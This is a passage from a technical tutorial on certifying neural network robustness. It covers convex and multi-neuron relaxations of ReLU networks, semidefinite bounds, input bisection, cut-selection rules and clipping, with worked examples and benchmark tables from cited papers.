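At radius 2, real adversarial examples exist, but the program doesn't find them because the relaxed minimum is still at x = 0.5, where the real margin is positive. The gap grows sharply beyond radius 1 because the third neuron becomes unstable and has a weight of −3.

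### When the relaxation is exact

The relaxed minimum can also correspond to a real run of the network, and it always does if every neuron is stable. With a starting input of 0.75 and a radius of 0.2, the first two neurons of the example network are always on and the third is always off, so the program contains no triangle relaxations and its minimum of 0.15 is exact.

The minimum can be exact with unstable neurons too, if it lies where the inequalities touch the ReLU. Take a starting input of 1.2 and a radius of 0.3. The third neuron's pre-activation then lies between −0.1 and 0.5, and its triangle allows outputs up to (x − 0.9)/1.2. The relaxed margin is

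x − 0.4 − 3(x − 0.9)/1.2 = 1.85 − 1.5x,

which is smallest at x = 1.5. There the upper line meets the ReLU, and the program's output of 0.5 is the real one. The minimum of −0.4 is therefore the network's real margin, and x = 1.5 is a real adversarial example.

The relaxation is exact at every radius for some networks. If a network has one hidden layer and no neuron has a negative weight in the output margin, the linear program makes each neuron's output as small as the triangle allows. The triangle's lower edges match the ReLU exactly, so the solution is always one the real network can produce.

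A verifier can check whether a minimum is exact by running the network on the input that the linear program returns and comparing the neuron outputs with those in the program's solution. The minimum is exact if they match. Otherwise, the input may still be a real counterexample, and Lin and colleagues check for this. A relaxation therefore may or may not lose the answer, and experiments are needed to measure how often it does on trained networks.

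### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Fast-Lin, CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method all loosen the triangle relaxation further to save time. When one of them returns "unknown", the cause might be this extra loosening rather than the triangle relaxation. In 2019, Salman, Yang and colleagues separated the two causes in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

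"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" proves that no method that encloses each activation function separately can give a better bound than the program with the tightest convex enclosures, which for ReLU are the triangles. For ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other functions, taking the dual of the original, non-convex problem gives the same best bound as taking the dual of the relaxed one. The paper calls this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

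They then solved the triangle program in full, using separate linear programs to bound every hidden neuron. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years. They compared the results with Wong and Kolter's fast bound and the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues, with a limit of one hour per run.

The table gives the robust error (100% minus the robust accuracy) of MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The share of images that a verifier cannot certify is an upper bound on this error. Where the mixed-integer program ran out of time, only a range for the true error is known.

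| Training | ℓ∞ radius | True robust error | Bound from the full triangle program | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With a linear-programming bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
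| With a linear-programming bound | 0.2 | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |

For the network trained on adversarial examples at radius 0.1, the full program lowers the bound by about 10 percentage points. But on at least 27% of the test images, the network is robust and the program still cannot prove it, so most of the error comes from the triangles. Training with a linear-programming bound reduces the error to under 3 points at both radii.

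Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the smallest perturbations found by PGD, a gradient attack that takes many small steps. The attack's distances were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii on MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times on CIFAR-10. These ratios come from ten images per dataset, and they may overstate the relaxation's error because the attack may miss smaller perturbations.

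They add that the barrier may not matter to someone who can choose how to train the network. Gowal and colleagues had reached state-of-the-art certified accuracy by training with interval arithmetic, even though it is looser than the triangle relaxation.

### Relaxing a neuron together with its inputs

The triangle limits a neuron's output by its pre-activation alone. Two inputs with the same pre-activation get the same limit, even if one of them could have a tighter one. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, illustrate the difference with a network that computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1:

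max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The pre-activation x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle allows outputs up to (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 it allows 0.5, which gives a maximum of 1.5 instead of 1. Suppose a classifier's output margin is 1.2 − max(x₁, x₂). The true smallest margin is 0.2, but the relaxed one is −0.3.

Two inequalities that use the inputs separately correct this:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ x₁  and  ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂.

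Adding x₂ to both sides of the second inequality shows that the maximum is at most 1, so the smallest margin is 0.2. At (0.5, 0.5), the inequalities still allow an output of 0.5. Any convex relaxation must allow this, because the point is halfway between (1, 0), where the output is 1, and (0, 1), where it is 0. But a convex relaxation can limit the output at (1, 1) to its true value, 0, because (1, 1) is a corner of the input region and does not lie between any two other allowed inputs.

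*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) derives the complete list of such inequalities for a ReLU neuron whose inputs each have a known range. The method still relaxes one neuron at a time, but it treats the weighted sum and the ReLU as a single function of several inputs. The improvement over the triangle relaxation at a single point can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

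The list of inequalities can be exponentially long, so a program cannot include all of it. But given a candidate solution, an algorithm can find the most violated inequality in time proportional to the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues solve the triangle program, add the most violated inequality for each neuron, and solve again, for three rounds. They also built a faster version that doesn't use a solver. It keeps one line below each neuron and one above, but may replace the upper line with one of the new inequalities.

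The experiments used the first 1,000 images of each test set, excluding those the network misclassified. The last column of the table gives the number of images on which a gradient attack failed, and no sound method could certify more than that number.

| Network | Triangle program | Fast version | Program with added inequalities | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 neurons | 201 | 279 | 429 | 842 |
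| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 neurons | 307 | 392 | 528 | 911 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 743 | 691 | 771 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 373 | 390 | 398 | 482 |

On the nine-layer network, the fast version certified more images than the triangle program and took 57 seconds per image instead of 2,825. A well-chosen inequality can thus help more than an exact solution to a looser program. On the six-layer network, the strongest method could not certify 413 images whose classification the attack also failed to change.

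### Relaxing several neurons together

Neurons in the same layer share an input, so their outputs are correlated. Roth explains that relaxing the neurons separately loses these correlations, because each neuron can have its own worst case. At radius 1 in the example network, the first neuron reaches 0.75 by mixing x = −1 with x = 1. The second neuron outputs 0.5 at x = 1, so the same mixture would give 0.375, but the relaxed program sets the second neuron's output to 0.

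An inequality that involves both outputs excludes this. Consider h₁ − h₂ in each combination of the two neurons being off or on:

- both off: 0;
- only the first on: x, which is at most 0.5;
- both on: x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5;
- only the second on: impossible.

The largest value is 0.5, so h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0.5 holds for every input. The output margin is then

0.6 − h₁ + 2h₂ ≥ 0.1 + h₂ ≥ 0.1,

which certifies radius 1 with the exact bound.

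At radius 1.2 the third neuron is also unstable. The same inequality raises the relaxed minimum from −0.675 to −0.325, which is still inconclusive. Relaxing all three neurons together gives the exact value of 0.1. The tightest joint relaxation is the convex hull of the real runs, the smallest convex set that contains them all. A linear function reaches its minimum over this hull at one of the real runs, so the relaxed minimum is exact. The same argument applies to the joint relaxation of all neurons in any network with one hidden layer. But finding the smallest output margin of such networks is NP-hard, so computing the convex hull cannot be easy in general.

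Practical methods therefore relax neurons in small groups. If each output's coefficient must be −1, 0 or 1, a pair of neurons has 4 joint inequalities to compute, a group of three has 20 and a group of four has 72. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, reduce the computation further by relaxing only two or three neurons together in each round. They choose neurons whose separate relaxations seem to loosen the final bound most. To bound a joint inequality, they work through the on/off combinations as above and keep the weakest bound.

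They added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness questions about MNIST networks, with a limit of 14,100 seconds per question. Marabou settled 202 with separate relaxations, 301 with joint inequalities for the selected neurons, and 94 with joint inequalities for nearly all neurons. The most extensive relaxation was usually too slow, but on one network that combines ReLU with multiplication and softmax, it settled all 36 questions, compared with 29 for the selected neurons and 10 for separate relaxations. It took an average of 6,485 seconds per question there, compared with 54 for the selected neurons.

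These counts are for Marabou as a whole, which uses the joint inequalities only to compute its initial bounds and then splits the remaining problem into cases. The experiment shows that better initial bounds shorten the search, but it doesn't measure how many questions the relaxation would settle by itself.

### Semidefinite and doubly non-negative relaxations

The output h of a ReLU with pre-activation z satisfies

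h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h(h − z) = 0,

and no other number does. Only the product is non-linear. A semidefinite relaxation introduces a new variable for each product of two quantities, such as x², xh₁ and h₁h₂, and arranges these variables in a square matrix. It does not require them to be real products. It requires only that the square of any weighted sum of the quantities, when multiplied out and rewritten with the new variables, is not negative. Matrices with this property are positive semidefinite. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for optimising over them, although no finite list of linear inequalities describes them.

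The basic semidefinite relaxation is not always enough. For the example network at radius 1, it still gives −0.15. Its solution is a mixture that puts weight 1/4 on x = −1, where the neurons output 0 and 0, and weight 3/4 on x = 1, where they output 1 and 0. The second neuron should output 0.5 at x = 1, but the relaxation requires h₂ ≥ x − 0.5 only on average. Since the average of x is 0.5, an output of 0 satisfies this constraint.

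A doubly non-negative relaxation also requires the product of any two non-negative quantities to be non-negative. One such product is h₁(h₂ − x + 0.5). In the mixture it is 0 at x = −1 and −0.5 at x = 1, so its average is −0.375 and the new condition excludes the mixture. For this network, the condition even makes the bound exact. Let D = 0.5 + h₂ − h₁. Multiplying out D² and using the ReLU equations gives

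0.5·D = D² + h₁(h₂ − x + 0.5) + h₂(h₁ − x).

No term on the right can be negative, so D cannot be negative either. This gives the same joint inequality as before, h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0.5, without anyone having to select the neurons.

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, compared this relaxation with exact results from mixed-integer programming on small ReLU networks with random weights, many with two inputs and a single hidden layer. The doubly non-negative relaxation was exact on all but two of the networks, while the basic semidefinite bounds became looser as the networks grew.

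The drawback is that the number of matrix entries grows with the square of the number of neurons. A standard solver ran out of memory on a toy network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the matrix as the product of a two-column matrix and its transpose, so that the number of variables grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. But the new problem is not convex, so a solver can stop at a local minimum. The value there may be above the network's true smallest margin, so it is not a sound lower bound.

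A separate procedure checks whether the solver has found the global minimum. It confirmed this for 84% to 100% of the networks, depending on their size, and never confirmed a wrong result. However, the check is a semidefinite program as large as the original one, so the method cannot yet prove results as fast as the factorised search finds them. It is also unknown whether the relaxation stays exact on larger, trained networks.

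*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) proposes a compromise between linear and semidefinite programs. It introduces variables for only some of the products and requires only selected 2 × 2 blocks of the matrix to be positive semidefinite.

### Which functions a relaxation can analyse exactly

Many networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation can be exact on one and loose on another. It is exact on a network if it finds the true smallest and largest output for every box of inputs. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute, have at least one ReLU network that a given relaxation analyses exactly.

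For functions of one input, the answer depends on the relaxation:

| Relaxation | Functions that only rise or only fall | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | yes | no | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Several neurons together | yes | yes | yes |

The absolute value |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows the difference between the first two rows. For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic allows each ReLU to output 1, so their sum can reach 2. The triangles limit the outputs to at most (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, the true maximum. Mirman and colleagues had already proved that no ReLU network for |x| allows an exact interval analysis.

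With two or more inputs, the triangle relaxation is inexact even for some very simple functions. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) allows an exact triangle analysis. This is surprising because max(x, y) never falls when an input rises, so its smallest and largest values over a box lie at two opposite corners and are easy to compute. But the theorem sets no minimum size for the error, because an earlier result showed that every continuous function on a bounded region has a network whose interval analysis is accurate to within any chosen error.

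Mao and colleagues asked whether joint relaxation can remove the problem entirely. They considered the strongest possible relaxation that works layer by layer, which takes the convex hull of all the neurons in a layer at once, and found a small network on which it still fails. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),  u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

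The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The network can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1), because when both neurons are on, u₁ + u₂ = −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. The true minimum of the output is 1. The convex hull includes (1, 1), where the output is 0. The constraints for the later layers cannot exclude this point, because they only relate u₁ and u₂ to the output, and 0 is the correct output for (1, 1). If the output margin is this output minus 0.5, the true smallest margin is 0.5 and the network is robust, but the relaxed minimum is −0.5.

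The example generalises. For any input region and any number, there is a network for which this relaxation's error exceeds that number. This would mean little by itself, because scaling up the last layer's weights also scales up the error, but Mao and colleagues prove that the relative error can be arbitrarily large too. Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not prevent this, even if each group includes 99% of the network's layers. Adding enough layers that pass their inputs on unchanged moves the two parts of the network that need to be considered together too far apart to fit in one group. Only a relaxation of the whole network at once is always exact. Similar results hold for sigmoid and tanh networks, and Mao and colleagues also checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

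Their theorem concerns networks as given, so it is consistent with the exact results for single functions. If we may replace a network with an equivalent one, the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation can be exact for every piecewise linear function, including max(x, y). The general proof adds layers that clip the output to its true range, so we must already know that range to build them. We can also keep the network unchanged and divide the input region. The relaxation is exact on a part of the region if every layer maps that part to a convex set, and a finite number of such parts always covers the whole region.

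## Bisecting the input region

At radius 1.2, the example network is robust, but the relaxed linear program returns "unknown". Its triangles are large because a single program covers every input from −1.2 to 1.2. Input bisection cuts this region into smaller boxes and solves a separate program for each box. Two cuts are enough to recover the exact noise margin of the example network. On networks with many inputs, the number of boxes can grow far too large for any computer to check.

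### The algorithm

Bisection starts with the box of all allowed inputs and treats every box in the same way:

1. Compute bounds on the pre-activations over the box, and solve the relaxed program for the smallest output margin.
2. If the result is positive, certify the box and move on to the next one.
3. Otherwise, run the real network on the input that the program returned. If the class changes, this input is a counterexample and the search ends.
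4. If the class stays the same, cut the box in half along one coordinate and repeat the procedure on both halves.

The verifier has proved the network robust on the whole region once it has certified every box that it did not cut. The boxes form a binary tree with the original region at its root. If the tree ends in n certified boxes, the verifier cut n − 1 larger ones, so it solved 2n − 1 programs for each rival class. It must also recompute the pre-activation bounds in every box, which takes many more programs if it uses linear programming to compute them.

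Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) use a stricter test in the third step in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*. They accept a violation only when every neuron is stable over the box, because the relaxed program is then exact. Running the network is very fast and can reveal a counterexample in a larger box.

### Why smaller boxes give tighter bounds

Suppose a box extends a distance r_i to either side of its centre in coordinate i. The pre-activation of a first-layer neuron with weights w then has a range of width

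2(|w_1|r_1 + … + |w_d|r_d).

Halving the box along coordinate i narrows a first-layer neuron's pre-activation interval by |w_i|r_i, where w_i is the neuron's weight on that coordinate and r_i is the box's half-width. With weights (3, −1) and r = 0.1 in both coordinates, the interval has width 0.8. Cutting the first coordinate reduces the width to 0.5, while cutting the second reduces it only to 0.7. The error of the neuron's triangle relaxation is at most a quarter of the width, so the first cut lowers this limit from 0.2 to 0.125. Some neurons also become stable in the smaller box, and the tighter bounds in turn tighten those of later layers.

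Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification*, prove two guarantees for any division of the region into parts. The first is soundness, meaning that the smallest of the parts' relaxed minima is a valid lower bound on the true margin over the whole region. This holds because the input with the smallest true margin lies in one of the parts, and that part's relaxed minimum cannot exceed the margin at that input.

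The second guarantee is that this bound is never looser than the one from a single program. If a neuron's pre-activation lies between l and u on the whole region and between l′ and u′ on a part of it, the triangle for the part lies inside the triangle for the whole region. The upper line of the smaller triangle joins two points on the ReLU's graph, and both lie on or below the upper line of the larger triangle, so the segment between them does too. Every solution of the part's program therefore satisfies the original program's constraints, and minimising over fewer solutions cannot give a lower result. Anderson and colleagues prove this for one hidden layer and state that the proof extends to deeper networks.

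The second guarantee applies to the full triangle program. Faster methods that choose one lower line per neuron can give a slightly worse bound on a part than on the whole region. For example, if a ReLU has output h and its pre-activation z lies between −1 and 0.9, CROWN's adaptive rule uses the lower line h ≥ 0. After a cut at −0.05, the rule switches to h ≥ z on the upper half, which allows an output of −0.05. A verifier can avoid this by keeping the bound from before the cut whenever it is better.

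### Two cuts on the example network

The table follows the algorithm on the example network at radius 1.2, where the true smallest margin is 0.1.

| Box | Unstable neurons | Relaxed minimum | True minimum | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 to 1.2 | all three | −0.675 | 0.1 | cut at 0 |
| −1.2 to 0 | none | 0.6 | 0.6 | certified |
| 0 to 1.2 | second, third | −0.15 | 0.1 | cut at 0.6 |
| 0 to 0.6 | second | 0.1 | 0.1 | certified |
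| 0.6 to 1.2 | third | 0.2 | 0.2 | certified |

The first cut makes the first neuron stable in both halves, which removes the largest error. On the positive half, the third neuron is still unstable, and its triangle relaxation allows an output of 0.083 at x = 0.5, where the true output is zero. The neuron's weight of −3 turns this error into a loss of 0.25.

The same calculation shows which radii the method can certify. On the box from 0 to ε, with ε slightly above 1, the third neuron's triangle allows outputs up to (ε − 1)x/ε. The relaxed margin is smallest at x = 0.5, where it equals

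0.1 − 1.5(ε − 1)/ε.

This reaches zero at ε = 15/14, or about 1.07. One program certifies every radius below 0.7, and the two programs that remain after a cut at 0 certify every radius below 1.07.

Now cut the positive half at ε/2. On the box from 0 to ε/2, the third neuron is off and the first is on. The second may be unstable, but its weight is positive, so its triangle causes no error. The minimum there is 0.1 when ε is between 1 and 1.3. On the box from ε/2 to ε, the first two neurons are on, and the relaxed margin is a straight line between its values at the two ends:

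ε/2 − 0.4  and  2.6 − 2ε.

Both are the network's real margins at those inputs and are positive for every ε between 1 and 1.3. Three linear programs therefore certify every radius below 1.3, which is the true noise margin.

Bisection also finds the counterexamples that the single program missed. At radius 1.4, the relaxed minimum on the whole region lies at x = 0.5, where the real margin is 0.1, and it stays there after the first cut. After the second cut, the program for the box from 0.7 to 1.4 returns x = 1.4 with a margin of −0.2. Running the network at x = 1.4 gives the same margin, which confirms the counterexample and ends the search.

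### Completeness up to a tolerance

The example needed only two cuts because it has one input and three neurons. For any network with one hidden layer, a short argument limits the remaining error. Take the input that the relaxed program returns and compute the network's real margin there. The real margin can exceed the relaxed one only because of neurons with a negative weight in the margin. With output weights c_i and pre-activation bounds l_i and u_i, the difference is at most

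the sum of |c_i| · (−u_i l_i)/(u_i − l_i) over the unstable neurons with c_i < 0.

The true smallest margin is at most the true margin at this input, so the same sum bounds the relaxation gap. Each fraction is at most a quarter of the neuron's pre-activation range. Halving every side of a box halves these ranges, and therefore halves the bound on the gap.

Anderson and colleagues state a similar result, in which the gap is at most a constant times the diameter of the largest part. To conclude that the gap vanishes as the parts shrink, they assume that one constant works for all possible parts. Their printed proof also uses an input at which every pre-activation takes its lowest value, which may not exist. For example, if one neuron computes x and another computes −x, they reach their lowest values at opposite ends of the interval. The argument from the triangles' errors avoids both problems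 for one hidden layer.

This makes bisection complete up to a small tolerance τ, such as 0.001. The verifier keeps cutting until the limit on the gap is below τ in every box, which takes a finite number of cuts. If the relaxed minimum in a box is then positive, the box is certified. Otherwise, the linear program has returned an input whose real margin is less than τ, so the class changes there or comes very close to changing. If every box is certified, the network is proved robust over the whole region.

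Without a tolerance, the search may never end if the smallest true margin is exactly zero, because the relaxed minimum can stay slightly below zero while the network's true margin at the returned input stays slightly above zero. Further bisection does not always make every neuron stable. For example, if a neuron switches on along the diagonal line x₁ = x₂, it stays unstable in the squares on the diagonal, however small they are, because they contain inputs from both sides of the line. If the smallest true margin is positive, the search still ends, because the triangles' errors eventually become smaller than the margin.

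A verifier that stops early remains sound. The boxes it has certified stay certified, and the smallest relaxed minimum among all uncut boxes is still a lower bound on the output margin. But if that minimum is zero or less and the verifier has found no counterexample, the answer for the whole region is "unknown". For example, stopping after one cut at radius 1.2 improves the bound from −0.675 to −0.15, but the answer is still "unknown". Solving another linear program can only make the bound more accurate, and the user decides how many to solve.

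### How many boxes

Halving the range of each of d inputs k times divides the region into 2^(kd) boxes. With 5 inputs and 3 halvings each, this gives 32,768 boxes, which is manageable. For an image of 784 pixels, halving each pixel's range only once gives about 10^236 boxes.

These numbers are for a complete grid. Bisection may need far fewer boxes because it cuts only those it cannot yet certify. But each cut achieves less when there are many inputs. If a first-layer neuron's weights all have the same magnitude and every input has the same range, halving one input's range narrows the neuron's pre-activation range by 10% with 5 inputs, but by only about 0.06% with 784 pixels.

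No efficient rule for choosing the cuts can always keep the number of boxes polynomial unless P = NP, because computing noise margins is NP-hard and each box takes only polynomial time to process.

The hardness proof from 3-SAT uses one input for each variable in the formula, so it needs networks with more and more inputs. If the number of inputs d is fixed, a network with one hidden layer of n neurons is easier to analyse, because its neurons can divide the input space into at most

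C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

linear regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. For 300 neurons and 5 inputs, this is about 20 billion, compared with 2 × 10^90 on/off patterns. An exact method that solves one linear program per region therefore takes polynomial time for any fixed d. However, the power of n in this bound is d itself, so the bound quickly becomes useless as inputs are added.

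### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers usually test input bisection on networks with few inputs. The standard example is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 5 inputs, 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and 5 outputs. The inputs are the distance to another aircraft, the angle to that aircraft, the angle of its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Each network covers a different combination of previous advice and vertical separation.

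The network's advice is the action with the lowest score. (The main text of Rubies-Royo and colleagues' paper gives the highest score instead, but their list of properties makes sense only with the lowest.)

Katz and colleagues used ten properties of these networks to test Reluplex. Each property covers a range of situations, whereas a noise margin concerns the surroundings of one input. Property 3, for example, describes an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, one angle lies within 0.06 radians of zero, and both speeds are high. The network must not advise "clear of conflict" anywhere in this box. Property 7 allows almost any distance, direction and speed. For these problems, the relaxed program bounds differences between the relevant scores instead of a classifier's output margin, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

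### Choosing the coordinate to cut

A natural choice is to cut the box along the input that affects the output most. ReluVal, a verifier that Wang and colleagues published in 2018, follows this idea. According to Rubies-Royo and colleagues, it computes an upper limit on how fast any output can change with each input, multiplies this limit by the box's length in that coordinate, and cuts along the coordinate with the largest product.

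The rule can waste cuts on an input that causes no relaxation error. Add a second input y to the example network, so that the output margin becomes

m(x) + 5·ReLU(y + 1).

Both inputs start at 0, and the allowed radius is 1. The new neuron is always on, so its output is linear and the program treats it exactly. The relaxed minimum is −0.15, the same as for m(x) alone. The margin changes by 5 per unit of y and by at most 2 per unit of x, so the gradient rule cuts y first. The half with y between −1 and 0 still has a minimum of −0.15. The rule cuts y again in this half, and the minimum again does not improve. The third cut is along x and certifies the remaining boxes, for a total of seven programs, whereas cutting x first would have taken three.

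Rubies-Royo and colleagues therefore use the dual multipliers, or shadow prices, of the linear programs to estimate how much each cut would tighten the bounds on the unstable neurons. A constraint's multiplier is the rate at which the optimum changes as the constraint's limit changes. In the first linear program of this reference, the constraint u + v ≤ 3 had the multiplier 1.5, so raising the limit from 3 to 3.1 lets the adversary subtract up to 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 more from the margin.

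The sides of an input box are also constraints. Cutting a box in half moves one side to the centre, so the multipliers give an estimate of the new bounds l′ and u′ for every neuron. In deeper layers, the estimate must also include the effect of the cut on the triangles in earlier layers, so Rubies-Royo and colleagues pass these rates of change forward through the network. For each possible cut, they add up u′ · |l′| over the neurons that would still be unstable, then choose the cut with the smallest total.

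In the two-input example, the first neuron contributes 1 × 1 and the second contributes 0.5 × 1.5, so the total before any cut is 1.75. Cutting y leaves the total unchanged. Cutting x at 0 reduces it to 0.25 on the positive half and 0 on the negative half, so this rule makes the useful cut immediately.

Solvers usually return the multipliers along with the solution, so the estimates take little extra computation. The estimates can be inaccurate, because a multiplier describes the effect of a small change, while a cut moves a side by half the width of the box. A poor estimate may lead to a wasted cut, but it can't produce a false certificate, because the verifier computes valid bounds for each new box.

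Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared the two rules on ACAS Xu, with a limit of three hours per network and no parallel computation. Both rules used the same linear programs, so the comparison isolates the effect of the cuts but does not measure the speed of ReluVal itself, which bounds the outputs by a different method. The table gives the total number of boxes in the search trees and the shadow-price rule's running time relative to the gradient rule's.

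| Property | Networks | Boxes, gradient rule | Boxes, shadow prices | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 5,241 | 4,541 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 42 | 464 | 164 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 42 | 84 | 82 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1 | 491 | 369 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 1 | 95 | 245 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 947 | 737 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1 | 105 | 63 | 0.77 |

The largest improvement was on property 3, where the trees shrank from 464 boxes to 164 and the time fell by almost two thirds. Property 4 had little room for improvement, because the verifier proved it on many networks without any cut.

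On property 8, by contrast, shadow prices led to 245 boxes instead of 95 and took about 22% longer. Rubies-Royo and colleagues point out that this property concerns a single network. The property is also false for that network, so the search stops at the first counterexample, and the size of the tree depends partly on which half the verifier happens to examine first.

The table leaves out three properties on which at least one search ran out of time. On property 2, the gradient rule left 4 of 34 networks unresolved and the shadow-price rule left 2. Each rule found violations in every network it settled. Only the shadow-price rule proved property 6 within the time limit, using 1,210 boxes. Neither rule settled property 7, which covers the broadest range of situations. Even with only five inputs, bisection can fail to finish in a reasonable time when the initial box is very large.

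### Cuts that follow the neurons

The errors come from the places where ReLUs switch, so the best cut may not be at the midpoint of a coordinate's range. Anderson and colleagues consider cutting along the surface where a neuron's pre-activation is zero, which makes that neuron stable in both parts. The cut is usually slanted, so the parts are no longer boxes, but each part adds only one inequality to the linear program.

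For a network with one hidden layer, cutting along all of these surfaces produces the network's linear regions. The relaxed programs are then exact, but there may be far too many of them. If only one cut can be made, Anderson and colleagues recommend choosing the neuron that contributes most to the sum that bounds the relaxation gap, because removing the largest term leaves the smallest possible bound.

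In the example network at radius 1.2, the first neuron contributes 0.6. The third contributes 0.55, because its larger weight nearly makes up for its smaller triangle. The second has a positive weight and contributes nothing. The rule therefore cuts at x = 0, which raises the relaxed minimum to −0.15. Cutting at x = 1, where the third neuron switches, would raise it only to about −0.17.

This cut is optimal only in a worst-case sense, because it minimises an upper bound on the gap, and a different cut may leave a smaller actual gap. The proof in the 2020 paper also assumes that the relaxed program and the real network have the same worst input. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, first replace this assumption with a weaker bound and then return to it for simplicity. The assumption is unnecessary,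 because the bound follows from comparing the relaxed and real margins at the relaxed program's worst input, as above.

Finding the cuts that minimise the actual error is much harder. The 2021 paper proves that choosing the best set of a given number of first-layer neurons to cut along is NP-hard. It also notes that a badly chosen cut may bring no improvement, as with the cuts along y in the two-input example.

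Anderson and colleagues first tested ten flowers on an iris classifier with four inputs and three ReLU outputs. The single relaxed program certified none of them. Cutting along the recommended neuron certified all ten and raised the average time from 0.26 to 0.48 seconds, while cutting along either of the other two neurons certified none. This confirms that the choice of cut matters, but the classifier is small enough to analyse exactly with eight programs. In a second experiment, with an additional layer of five neurons, the recommended cut again gave the best bound, although the theorem does not cover that case.

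### Removing the part that is already safe

When a relaxed program fails to certify a box, its result may still prove that part of the box is safe. Methods such as CROWN produce a linear lower bound on the output margin over the whole box. Wherever this bound is positive, the margin is positive too, so only the rest of the box still has to be checked. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses these bounds to shrink boxes before cutting them further.

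At radius 0.8 in the example network, CROWN's bound is

m(x) ≥ 0.6 − (x + 0.8)/2 = 0.2 − x/2.

It is positive for every x below 0.4. The verifier can therefore replace the box from −0.8 to 0.8 with the box from 0.4 to 0.8. The first neuron is always on in this smaller box, and the relaxed minimum rises from −0.05 to 0.1, which certifies the radius without any cuts.

With several inputs, the unproved part is usually not a box. Zhou and colleagues propose two ways to handle this. Relaxed clipping replaces the unproved part with the smallest box that contains it. A simple formula gives this box for each linear bound. Complete clipping keeps the linear inequality and uses it directly when recomputing the bounds on individual neurons.

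Complete clipping can tighten a bound even when relaxed clipping gains nothing. Suppose two inputs, x and y, lie between 0 and 1, and only the inputs with x + y ≥ 1 still need checking. These form a triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The smallest box around it is the original square, so relaxed clipping doesn't help. A neuron with the pre-activation x + y − 0.8 has a lower bound of −0.8 over the square. Complete clipping uses the inequality to raise this bound to 0.2, so the neuron is always on in the triangle.

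Complete clipping must minimise a linear function over a box with one additional inequality. Zhou and colleagues do this without a solver by searching for the best multiplier β for the inequality. For any β ≥ 0, adding β times the inequality to the function gives a new linear function. Its minimum over the box has a closed form and, by weak duality, is a valid lower bound. As β grows, this bound rises and then falls along a line with a finite number of kinks, so sorting the kinks is enough to find the highest point. With several inequalities, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time, which still gives a valid bound but may not reach the best one.

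In one comparison, a round of these updates took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor. A commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds for the same task, and its bounds were only slightly more accurate.

Zhou and colleagues added clipping to the verifier α,β-CROWN and counted the boxes on three sets of problems that the verifier handles by input bisection. Times are totals over the problems that each version solved.

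| Problems | Method | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | no clipping | 7,154,387 | 281 s |
| ACAS Xu | relaxed clipping | 3,124,100 | 151 s |
| ACAS Xu | complete clipping | 1,533,068 | 169 s |
| lsnc (stability of controllers) | no clipping | 142,293,985 | 115 s |
| lsnc | relaxed clipping | 92,402,227 | 99 s |
| lsnc | complete clipping | 5,334,421 | 84 s |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | no clipping | 4,440,252 | 1,581 s |
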